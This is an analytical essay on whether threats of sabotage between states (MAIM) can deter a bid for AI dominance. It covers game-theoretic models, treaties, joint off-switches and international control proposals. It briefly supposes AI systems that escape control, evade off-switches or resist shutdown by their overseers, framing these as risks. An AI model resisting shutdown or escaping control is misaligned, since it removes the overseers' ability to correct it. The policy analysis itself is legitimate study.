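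The leader can foresee an early attack and may act first. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that a state could protect its AI by attacking its adversary's means of sabotage, though this could start a major war. He adds that a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. In a RAND commentary that Mazarr quotes, Mueller, Rehman and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia and easily misreads it.

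The state that is behind has more reason to strike first. If sabotage disabled both projects, the leader would lose more, so the follower might gladly accept the exchange. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. Threatening only to sabotage the follower's project in return would therefore deter very little, and the leader would have to threaten something outside the AI sector. Tabletop games show some sign of this temptation. In one, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players risk nothing real, though, so a game may overstate how readily governments would do the same.

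Mueller is less alarmed than this reasoning might suggest. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the damage they would do is obvious and leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. He worries more about small, deniable attacks that look safe and then escalate. He also suggests that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let the United States make the expensive discoveries, then steal or copy the results and rely on being better at using them. If Chinese leaders think this way, they have little reason to strike first. But the United States would also have little reason to fear Chinese sabotage, so MAIM would not restrain its AI development.

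### Escaping vulnerability

A state that expects sabotage can protect its project by hardening its data centres and networks, hiding its work, or spreading it over more sites. In the earlier example, a bid for dominance was worth 100 if it succeeded, cost 10 to attempt, and had a 50 per cent chance of success without interference. If sabotage would defeat nine out of ten bids that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 5 per cent, and the bid's expected value of 5 is less than its cost. If the state spends another 10 on protection, so that sabotage would defeat only half of those bids, the chance of success rises to 25 per cent, and the expected value of 25 is more than the total cost of 20.

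Protection has its own problems. Mueller notes that a state pays for most of it in advance. An attacker can also look for whatever the builder has left exposed. A buried data centre still needs electricity, and a secure network still depends on staff whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten. Partial protection may therefore help little. But a builder needs only enough protection to make the bid worthwhile, and its rival cannot know how much the builder thinks is enough.

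Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement not to harden AI projects against sabotage, modelled on the ABM Treaty. That treaty originally allowed each superpower to defend two areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The limits were fairly easy to check because missile defences need large radars. American satellites detected a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Soviet leaders admitted the violation six years later. The delay did little harm because one radar could not protect a whole country.

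The treaty also asked the superpowers to give up missile defences that barely worked. Mueller argues that both sides stayed vulnerable far more because of the physics of missile defence than because of any American wish to remain so. Hardening an AI project against sabotage might work much better, in which case a state would give up more by agreeing not to do it and gain more by cheating.

Many of the measures a ban would have to cover are also hard to detect, and states need some of them for other reasons.

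| Protective measure | Would it also stop thieves or terrorists? | Could a rival check a ban from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres underground | It would stop some physical attacks | Often, because construction takes years |
| Air and missile defences | They would stop drones | Partly, because launchers can move |
| Spreading work over more sites | It would limit the damage from any one attack | Only if the sites are large |
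| Better cybersecurity | Yes, especially theft | Hardly at all |
| Hidden backup copies of models | They would help after an attack, but give thieves more to steal | No |

A ban could plausibly cover underground construction, but it could not cover cybersecurity without inspections intrusive enough to help an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states used cyberattacks than missiles, but the verifiable part of the ban would keep data centres exposed to missile strikes, which carry the greatest risk of war. Developers would meanwhile keep closing the security gaps that allow milder sabotage.

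The total risk from staying vulnerable also grows over time. Suppose that five foreign agencies or criminal groups each have a 4 per cent chance a year of stealing a dangerous model because its developer keeps security low enough for a rival to get in. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent within a year and 64 per cent within five years. A government might accept those odds for a short transition but would be unlikely to accept them permanently.

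Mueller doubts that a state could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. The American AI sector is large and has many duplicate parts, so it might be hard to expose sufficiently. The rival would also have to believe that it could do enough damage to discourage bad behaviour. And most of the sector belongs to private companies, whose owners would have to leave their property exposed to reassure a foreign government.

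Events in 2026 are pushing owners to protect their AI facilities. The Emirates plans to disperse its AI campus, and Yandex has decided to move its supercomputers. Both were reacting to ordinary wars rather than to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but these protections would also weaken a rival's threat of sabotage.

### More than two states, and private companies

When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, the Bush administration said it needed defences against terrorists and states such as North Korea, none of which were parties to the treaty. A ban on hardening AI projects would face the same pressure. If the United States protected its data centres against Russia or a terrorist group, it would also be protecting them against China.

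Having more states able to sabotage a project would seem to strengthen the threat, but it would also make false alarms more likely. If each rival independently had a 50 per cent chance of stopping a real bid, one rival would stop half of all bids and three would stop nearly 88 per cent. If each rival also had a 5 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack would rise to about 14 per cent with three rivals.

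The rivals might also each wait for another to act, since everyone benefits from stopping the bid but only the attacker risks retaliation. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one attack is enough, and attacking costs a state half of what it gains from stopping the bid. In the version where identical states decide separately and none can be sure what the others will do, the chance that nobody attacks is

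(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)),

where *c* is the cost of attacking, *b* the benefit of stopping the bid, and *n* the number of states that could attack. With two such states, nobody attacks 25 per cent of the time. With five, nobody attacks about 42 per cent of the time. A larger group may therefore be less reliable against a real bid, unless its members agree in advance who will act.

Many states could not sabotage an American or Chinese project, so MAIM gives them no threat of their own. They depend on the stronger states to prevent domination, and those states could agree to share power between themselves and leave everyone else out. Nuclear weapons might still protect a weak state. In another chapter of the same collection, Fearon argues that even a country with a superb AI-driven defence industry would struggle to conquer or coerce North Korea. A weak state without nuclear weapons might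 conclude that it should acquire some.

Private companies complicate the standoff further because the threat is aimed at a government that may not be in charge of the project. If a Chinese threat persuaded the White House but not an American laboratory, the White House would have to stop the laboratory. The laboratory's owners would think mainly about profits and domestic competitors, and would not suffer most of the harm from a war. Mueller expects American companies to resist protective measures that make them less efficient. Their resistance could help the standoff last by leaving their projects open to sabotage, although the companies would be neglecting security rather than agreeing to remain vulnerable.

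Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American laboratory. They would then have less reason to fear American domination, but they might fear an accident more, because the government they could threaten would have less power to prevent one.

### Whether the prize is too large

Some critics doubt that any threat could outweigh the attraction of superintelligence. One version of the argument compares superintelligence to a jackpot of unlimited value. In the deterrence formula from the background section, a state goes ahead when *pG* > *c* + *rL*. If the gain *G* is infinite, any chance of success justifies the attempt, however large the cost or penalty.

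Taken literally, this would also justify accepting almost certain nuclear war for a slightly better chance of winning. The rival would face an equally unlimited loss, so it would have to accept the same risk to stop the bid, and nobody could use the formula to predict which side would give way. Governments do not value anything this way. But a very large finite prize is still a problem. If success were worth 1,000 rather than 100 in the earlier example, sabotage alone would have to reduce the chance of success below 1 per cent, which means defeating more than 49 out of 50 bids that would otherwise succeed. Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable.

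According to a critique published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. On this view, each state would race even if it thought disaster likely, because only the winner would get the prize, everyone would share the risk of extinction, and holding back would mean certain defeat.

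This holds even when the risk of catastrophe is high. Suppose a state values winning at 100, surviving a defeat at 20 and catastrophe at 0, and has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. If a race brings a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 30 to the state. Giving up is worth 20, assuming that the rival then proceeds carefully enough to avoid disaster. The state would stop racing only once the risk of catastrophe passed two-thirds, and it would never stop if it considered defeat as bad as catastrophe.

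But a state that can sabotage its rival has another choice besides racing and giving up. Suppose it holds back, and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of preserving a balance of power that it values at 50. If sabotage fails, it suffers the defeat worth 20. Before counting any risk of war, holding back is then worth 38, which is better than racing. The Lowy Institute critique concludes that only restructuring the game could stop the race, and threatening sabotage is one way to try. Whether it succeeds depends on how well the sabotage works and how much risk of war it brings.

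More formal work gives some support to the pessimists. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest one, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. So does repeated play, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These conclusions depend on the values assigned to each outcome, which nobody has measured for superintelligence.

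Fearon disputes the critics' premise that the winner would take everything, because he expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the countries that have them. An AI-enabled strike would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear forces on the first attempt, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep control systems off the internet, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Better weapons and a richer economy would not let the winner conquer a nuclear power, so winning would be worth much less than the critics assume.

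If Fearon is right, a bid for dominance is easier to deter because there is less to win. But rivals also have less reason to risk war to stop it, so their threats of sabotage are less believable. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect peace than to expect MAIM to work. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI, which could endanger a nuclear power even if no one tried to conquer it.

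Leaders' beliefs about what AGI would bring may matter more than what it would actually bring. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and last. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do, but admits that companies seeking investment have an incentive to oversell it and are more likely to be heard. Advocates of MAIM face a similar difficulty, because they need governments to take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten sabotage, but the same belief makes governments more likely to race or strike early.

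### Deterrence compared with racing

A government that doubted MAIM would last might race instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather hold back together than race together. The numbers indicate only how each state ranks the outcomes.

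They reply that racing is more dangerous than this table implies. It raises the risk that AI escapes control, that someone misuses it, that another state starts a preventive war, that a series of disruptions causes social collapse, or that people gradually hand over power to machines. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

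Suppose the extra risk reduces the payoff for racing alone to 2.5, and for racing together to 1. A state now does better to hold back if its rival does (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better to race if its rival races, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that racing might make sense if an opponent were certain to race, but that no state can be certain of this, and each can influence what the other does.

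A threat of sabotage could reduce the rival's payoff from racing alone and protect a state that holds back. If the ability to disable the rival's project raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival raced. This is the strongest case for deterrence over racing, but it fails if the rival hardens its project against sabotage and the payoff falls back towards 0.

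Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on cooperation than on deterrence, which they recommend only "perhaps", and only if states craft it carefully. One reason for care is that hardening would make cyberattacks less effective, so states would depend more on threatening missile strikes. That would bring back much of the danger of war that makes racing unattractive.

### What RAND's alternatives would give up

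If vulnerability is hard to maintain, states could try to build a peace that does not depend on it. In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting power grids and other infrastructure, and preparing society to function during disruptions.

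The plan depends on a forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers one side complete control. The need to test new discoveries and build factories for new products would slow their effects further. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, and attacking another country's data centres would not prevent these.

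Resilient Equilibrium does better than MAIM in a crisis, because a government that relies on resilience does not need to act quickly. But it gives up the ability to stop a rival's project. If an intelligence recursion turned a six-month lead into a lead of several years, protecting the follower's own data centres would not help it catch up. Resilience might limit the harm from a rival's AI that had escaped control, but it would not prevent the escape.

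The promise not to attack is also least reliable when it is most needed, because a state that expected to be dominated would have strong reason to break it. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to work alone. Resilience makes the promise easier to keep, since a state gives up little by ruling out an attack that would probably fail, but this also means that the promise adds less protection than it seems to.

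Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is less ambitious about relations with China. The United States would try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It would make its AI sector more resilient and learn to develop countermeasures quickly as adversaries found new military uses for AI. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

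An advantage of this strategy is that the United States could start without anyone's agreement. It also avoids the question of when a rival has crossed a red line, because it aims to counter particular weapons rather than stop AI research. But countermeasures have to arrive in time. A follower using weaker AI might be able to counter one new weapon a year, but not one a week. The strategy also doesn't slow AI development, so it provides no extra time for negotiation or safety research, and that extra time is one of the main benefits MAIM is supposed to have.

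Resilience may have benefits even if nobody attacks. Another RAND paper suggests that as damaging AI incidents become more common, being able to manage them could give a company or country a strategic advantage. A government might therefore pay for backups and better security without believing in either MAIM or an approaching recursion. That makes resilience easier to sustain than deliberate vulnerability, which is a burden every year and helps only if the threat of sabotage prevents a bid.

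Mueller thinks governments would almost certainly mix these approaches. Some parts of them are compatible. Getting better at identifying attackers, for example, helps a state whether it relies on threats or resilience. But a state cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

A promise of restraint would be hard to combine with a sabotage capability kept in reserve. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended both diplomatic channels with China on AI and an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. Preparing for both is sensible for a government that does not know how fast AI will advance. But China could not count hidden access to its computer networks as it could count missiles, so it would have no good way to tell whether the United States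 had given up the option of sabotage.

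## Whether the threat could hold a power-sharing agreement in place

Under a power-sharing agreement, both states could keep their ability to sabotage each other's AI projects and agree on when they may use it. Sabotage would then serve as the agreement's backstop. This would work only if the state leading in AI did better by keeping the agreement than by making a bid for dominance.

### When keeping the agreement pays

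Let a successful bid be worth 1 to the leader, and let *s* be the value of its share under the agreement. If the leader makes a bid and its rival stops it, the leader ends up with *f*. Let *d* be the chance that the rival stops the bid. On average the bid is worth (1 − *d*) + *df*, so the leader does at least as well by complying when

*d* ≥ (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

Nobody has measured these quantities for superintelligence, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the leader's share is worth 0.5 and a failed bid would leave the leader with 0.2, *d* must be at least 0.625.

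To stop a bid, the rival has to detect it, be willing to respond, and respond effectively. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, the rival has only a 51.2 per cent chance of stopping the bid. The bid is then worth about 0.59 to the leader, more than its share under the agreement, so the agreement fails. Each step would need at least about an 85.5 per cent chance of success for the agreement to hold.

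Wildeford and Delaney ask whether states can make stable agreements on advanced AI without perfect visibility, verification or trust. In this example they can, but there is little room for error. The leader acts on its own estimate of the chances, and no government could tell an 80 per cent chance from an 85.5 per cent one. If all three chances were really 85.5 per cent but the leader thought one was 70 per cent, it would make the bid.

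The danger of the technology itself makes the agreement easier to keep. Suppose a bid that nobody stops has a 20 per cent chance of ending in total loss, perhaps because the AI escapes control. An unstopped bid is then worth 0.8 rather than 1. If *v* is the value of an unstopped bid, the condition becomes

*d* ≥ (*v* − *s*) / (*v* − *f*),

and the rival needs only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the bid. Three chances of 80 per cent would now be just enough. A leader that dismissed the danger would still need the higher figure, so evidence about the risk of losing control could do as much for the agreement as better sabotage.

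A larger share also makes up for weaker sabotage. In the table, the bid again carries no risk of total loss, and *f* is still 0.2.

| Value of the leader's share | Chance of stopping a bid that would make it comply | Chance needed at each of the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 79.4% |
| 0.7 | 37.5% | 72.1% |

The rival also has to comply. If two equally advanced states each had a 51.2 per cent chance of stopping the other, each would want a share of at least 0.59, so no division of a fixed total could satisfy both. An unequal division might work if one state is behind. Suppose the rival's bid would be worth only 0.6 even if nobody stopped it, because it might well fail anyway. The rival would then settle for about 0.40, which leaves just enough for the leader.

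The two shares could be worth more than 1 in total, because an agreement also spares both states the risks of a race. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that the gains from cooperation grow under uncertainty, as rivals recognise that they all face the same dangers. If each state valued its half at 0.6, a 50 per cent chance of stopping a bid would be enough to keep both in the agreement. The same reasoning implies that an agreement is easier to reach early, before either state becomes confident of winning.

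Harsher punishment would reduce *f*, what the leader keeps after a failed bid, but it could also make the threat less believable. If the leader kept nothing, the rival would need only a 50 per cent chance of stopping a bid to deter it. But if the harsher response carried so much risk of war that the chance of the rival being willing to use it fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the rival's overall chance of stopping a bid would fall from 51.2 to 38.4 per cent. That is below the 50 per cent needed, so the leader would still do better by making the bid, despite having more to lose if caught.

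### If halting costs as much as sabotage

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged. In the formula, this means that *s* equals *f*. The chance of stopping a bid must then be 100 per cent, because a leader that loses the same amount either way should make a bid unless it is certain to fail.

The objection is slightly too strong, because a state that halts saves the cost of the bid and probably keeps data centres that an attacker would have damaged. If complying and failing were both worth 0.2, but making the bid reduced the state's payoff by 0.1, the rival would need an 87.5 per cent chance of stopping the bid to deter it. Past sabotage still gives no reason to expect a chance that high.

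Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected rivals to respond with escalating sabotage. This may be true, but it doesn't explain what the state would gain by stopping before the sabotage began. Their claim that deterrence could press reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements" comes closer to an answer, because such an arrangement gives the leading state something to lose.

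The threat of sabotage works better if the leader gets a real share by complying. Suppose outright success is worth 1 to the leader and failure 0.2. If halting would also leave it with 0.2, it has almost no reason to halt. If halting brings it 0.5, a 62.5 per cent chance of failure is enough to make halting as good as continuing. Much of this share may consist of things the leader could have built anyway, such as commercial AI services that the agreement permits. Its rival contributes by leaving those services alone, sharing its own discoveries, and giving up its own bid.

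The leader must also lose its share if it breaks the agreement. If it could make a bid, fail, and still return to half the benefits, *f* would be close to 0.5 and the threat would again have to be almost certain to work. But excluding the leader permanently would leave it no reason to behave well afterwards. The parties could instead suspend its share and restore it gradually as inspectors confirmed that the project had stopped.

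### Safety for those who comply

A threat restrains the leader only if the leader can avoid it by complying. Suppose there is a chance *a* that the rival attacks a compliant leader, through a mistake or bad faith, and that this also leaves the leader with *f*. The condition becomes

*d* ≥ 1 − (1 − *a*)(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If a leader that keeps to the agreement still has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, the rival's chance of stopping a real bid must rise from 62.5 to 70 per cent to deter one. If the rival would attack whatever the leader did, the leader would be deterred only if a bid were certain to fail.

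A rival that responds to weak evidence may therefore undermine its own threat. Suppose its chances of detecting a bid, being willing to respond and responding effectively are each 86 per cent, which gives it about a 64 per cent chance of stopping a bid. That is enough to deter the leader if the rival never attacks a compliant leader. By acting on weaker evidence, the rival might raise its chance of detection to 95 per cent and its chance of stopping a bid to about 70 per cent. But if it then had a one-in-four chance of attacking a compliant leader, it would need an almost 72 per cent chance of stopping a bid to deter one, so the leader would do better to break the agreement.

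Mazarr's proposed promises not to attack AI projects would address this fear. He suggests that the United States could also use new AI-enabled capabilities with restraint, so that it does not seem to be planning to subjugate others. But an unconditional promise not to attack would remove the backstop, so a power-sharing agreement needs a conditional one, in which each party promises to leave the other's projects alone as long as they stay within the limits.

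That promise is worth little unless both sides know what the limits allow. The most detailed attempt to write such limits down is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

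Under the draft, the parties would assume that anyone who exceeded these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. This presumption is harsh, but it helps a government that wants to comply, because the government has to prove only that it stayed within the limits, not that its intentions are peaceful. The draft also commits the parties to a dispute process intended to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", its term for measures the parties take against a suspected danger.

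Wildeford and Delaney suggest that states could agree to make AI infrastructure more specialised. A worried rival could more easily spare a data centre equipped only to serve customers than one that could quickly switch to research. The owner would lose flexibility but gain some protection against mistaken sabotage.

### When the threat expires

The discussion so far assumes that when the leader decides whether to begin a bid, its rival can still interrupt it. The rival's chance of doing so will probably fall as the leader's AI gets better at defending the project, perhaps to zero once the leader has superintelligence.

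Rearranging the formula gives 1 − *d*(1 − *f*) as the smallest share the leader would accept. The table again uses 0.2 for *f* and treats the total as fixed at 1.

| Rival's chance of stopping a bid | Least the leader would accept | Most that could be left for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

The commitment problem returns as soon as the threat of sabotage weakens. The leader could then want to break an even split that it was content to keep a few years earlier, even if neither government has changed its aims.

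Sabotage can also achieve less after a superintelligence is finished. During development, a rival can disable the large site where the system is being built. Once the owner has copied the finished system elsewhere, an attack on the owner's chips could limit what it does but not eliminate it.

The rival may also have become reluctant to attack. If its share consisted of medicines, income or computing time from the leader's system, attacking that system would cut off the share. This dependence would give the leader power over the rival as the rival's own threat weakened. The leader could withhold part of the share and expect the rival to accept the loss in order to keep the rest.

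A leader's compliance while sabotage is still possible provides little reassurance that it will comply later. It would comply at first whether it intended to honour the agreement permanently or was waiting until sabotage became impossible. Even ten years without a violation might be due only to the threat.

Whether the threat could hold an agreement in place depends on what superintelligence would allow its owner to do. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them, the leader could not subdue a nuclear-armed rival, and an unstopped bid might be worth only 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A 25 per cent chance of stopping the bid would then be enough to protect the split. The kind of resilience Frelinger and Mueller propose would also help, by leaving the winner less to gain. But if the leader could achieve a strategic monopoly, the rival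 would have no threat left to make.

Threatened sabotage can protect a power-sharing agreement while states are developing superintelligence, but probably not for long afterwards. Whatever maintains the division of power after that has to be working before the threat fades.

### What could take over from the threat

The main proposals reduce the leader's temptation in different ways.

| Proposal | How it discourages a bid | What could defeat it after superintelligence |
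|---|---|---|
| Joint off-switches | A rival can stop a project without attacking it | Copies running on chips with no switch |
| Staged development with equal access | A bid would start with almost no lead | A large advance between exchanges |
| A jointly run project | Neither state can use the system alone | Seizure of the site, or theft of a copy |
| A halt enforced by treaty | Nobody comes close enough to make a bid | The halt ends without a plan for sharing |
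| Switches held by many states | No single government can protect a violator | Capture of the body that runs the system |
| Punishment by the superintelligence | Success might bring no reward | An AI that obeys only its makers |

Joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, would improve two of the three chances the threat depends on. A government would be more willing to send a command that halts a project than to order missile strikes, and the command would be more likely to work. If both chances rose to 95 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bid would give an overall chance of about 72 per cent, well above the 62.5 per cent in the example.

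Because the switch is so easy to use, a compliant state might also fear that its rival would press it during a trade dispute. The parties could agree that a shutdown would end after a short time unless inspectors found a violation. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for emergency changes to their training limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could impose these changes immediately, but they would expire after thirty days without further approval.

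A host government could also disconnect the switch. Threatened sabotage would still be useful, because tampering with the switch is a more clear-cut act than crossing a threshold in AI research, and a rival could name it in advance as a reason to attack. But the switch works only on chips fitted with it. It would not stop a finished superintelligence that its owner had copied to other hardware, and it might not stop one that could find a way around the switch.

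Staged development would limit the size of the lead. The parties would advance one agreed stage at a time, and both would have access to the resulting system before either began the next stage. If this reduced the value of an unstopped bid from 1 to 0.6, the rival would again need only a 25 per cent chance of stopping it. That requires about a 63 per cent chance of success at each of the three steps from detection to effective response, which is far more plausible than 85.5 per cent.

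The exchanges would have to become more frequent as research accelerated. If one state secretly developed AI at ten times the ordinary pace for a month, it would gain nine months of ordinary progress on the other. With weekly exchanges, it could gain at most about two months. Before each step, the parties would have to check that the last system was safe and that neither had gone further than it admitted. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests that objective benchmarks could verify compliance without exposing how a system works, though a state could still keep its best model out of the tests.

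A major advantage of equal access is that it can outlast the threat of sabotage. If each state has the system and enough chips to run it, neither depends on the other's promise to share. Access without chips would be worth much less, so the state with more computing power would have to let its rival catch up or guarantee it the use of some data centres. The drawback is that two governments would then have a system that might escape control, and a thief or a careless official in either country could release it.

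A single jointly run project would avoid having two copies of the system. Its designers could require both governments' permission before the system carried out any important task, and divide the technical means of running it so that neither government could run it alone. Each government's share of control would then be built into the system, and the leader could not withdraw the other's share by missing a payment.

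A joint AI project would have to be housed in one of the countries, and that country's government could send in soldiers to seize it. Staff from either country might also copy what they worked on. Until the system was finished, the other government could deter a seizure by threatening to destroy the site. After that, control would have to be divided well enough that the host gained little from seizing its half. It isn't clear that engineers could guarantee this against someone with years to work on the problem and very capable AI to help.

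Neither arrangement does much to reduce the danger that nobody can control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as one existing proposal, but they think the only acceptable course for now is not to build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make it share human values. They would consider a globally monitored project later, as one possible condition for lifting restrictions.

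### Enforcement under MIRI's draft treaty

A halt preserves the threat of sabotage, since no party gets close to the capabilities that would defeat it. Scher and colleagues propose one that could last for decades. It would limit training runs, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility.

The limits on chips and research reinforce one another. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily carry out a forbidden training run. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in less than two months. They would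 therefore restrict research as well as chips, although they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Enforcement of the treaty starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, parties could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Every party would also agree to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent such development in countries outside the treaty. Sabotage would then be grounded in an agreement that most states had joined, so the saboteur could expect less condemnation than a state acting alone.

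The treaty is weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, which would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could take new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could therefore act against Russia or a company in a third country, but hardly against either of its own members. The same rules seem to let either member refuse a surprise inspection of its own sites, although the draft also protects each government's independent efforts to check on the other.

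If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would probably have to enforce it alone. The enforcing country would be in a better position than under MAIM because it would have a clear limit, regular inspections and a record of the violation. But it would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, so the treaty would do more to help each country detect a violation than to make it willing to respond.

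Other states might also have little time to respond if a state openly abandoned the treaty, because the draft lets existing chips remain in use and that state might build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of present AI, and rely on verification and political will to compensate for the added risk.

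A halt also postpones the question of how to share power. The draft divides authority over the restrictions but doesn't settle who would control a future superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might require a solution to the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. If they lifted the restrictions without one, each state would again want to be first, and the threat of sabotage would start to weaken. The halt would help by giving governments time to build and test joint institutions.

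Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such a treaty. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Spreading the power to stop a project

If only two states can enforce an agreement, they have to rely on each other, and everyone else has to rely on them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an extension of MAIM, would give many states a means of enforcement. An international organisation would bring most of the computing power used for advanced AI into a few monitored sites. Member states would run the resulting systems for approved purposes, and a minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to switch the chips off.

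A voting threshold can make a real bid easier to stop without making false alarms common. Suppose there are ten members, three votes are enough to stop a project, and each member has a 50 per cent chance of voting to stop a real bid and a 5 per cent chance of voting to stop a harmless project. If they decide independently, they will stop about 95 per cent of real bids but only about 1 per cent of harmless projects. If one vote were enough, they would stop almost every real bid, but also about 40 per cent of harmless projects.

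Real governments would not decide independently. Allies share intelligence and would make the same mistakes, and a large state could press smaller ones to vote with it. This would reduce the advantage of requiring several governments to agree, but such a rule would still protect a compliant state better than one that lets each government act alone.

The strategy keeps unilateral attacks as a last resort, in case someone captures the organisation or a state holds on to chips that the switches cannot reach. This prevents the organisation from becoming the only body with real power, but it also brings back the risk that a single frightened government attacks by mistake, which the vote was meant to reduce.

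The organisation would have most of the world's most capable AI, so its directors would hold the power that the agreement was meant to keep from any one state. The proposed safeguards include fixed terms, limits on how the organisation may use its own AI, and the members' power to impose a pause. These would probably work while members could still shut down the sites. If the organisation's systems became able to resist a shutdown, the members' threat would no longer work, as would happen between two rival states, and the members would have even less computing power of their own than those states.

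### Punishment after the fact

The remaining proposal relies on the superintelligence itself for enforcement. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim, a researcher who writes on AI risk, proposes that states and companies publicly agree on how a future superintelligence should treat anyone who broke an agreement in order to build it. He argues that it should punish them by more than they gained. If the system shared human values, it would understand treachery, know of the public agreement from its training data, and perhaps act on it.

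In the formula, this lowers the value of success. If the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its own superintelligence will take away everything it gains, an unstopped bid is worth 0.8, and a 50 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If the leader thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it has no reason to break an even split, even if nobody can sabotage its project. This is the only remedy here that becomes stronger as the AI becomes more powerful.

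The threat works only if the leader cannot build an AI that simply obeys. Manheim accepts that a system might follow its makers' wishes and ignore earlier commitments, but argues that building one would be disastrous for them too, because nobody could trust it. This may be true, but a government bidding for dominance would want an obedient system more than anything else. It might well believe it had one, so the governments that most need deterring are the least likely to worry about the punishment.

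The leader could also try to keep the agreement out of the training data, or train the system to disregard it. Manheim thinks wide publicity would make keeping it out nearly impossible. Developers have more control over how a model responds to what it has learned, but that control is far from complete. The leader could not be certain that its training had worked, and that doubt might give it some reason to keep the agreement.

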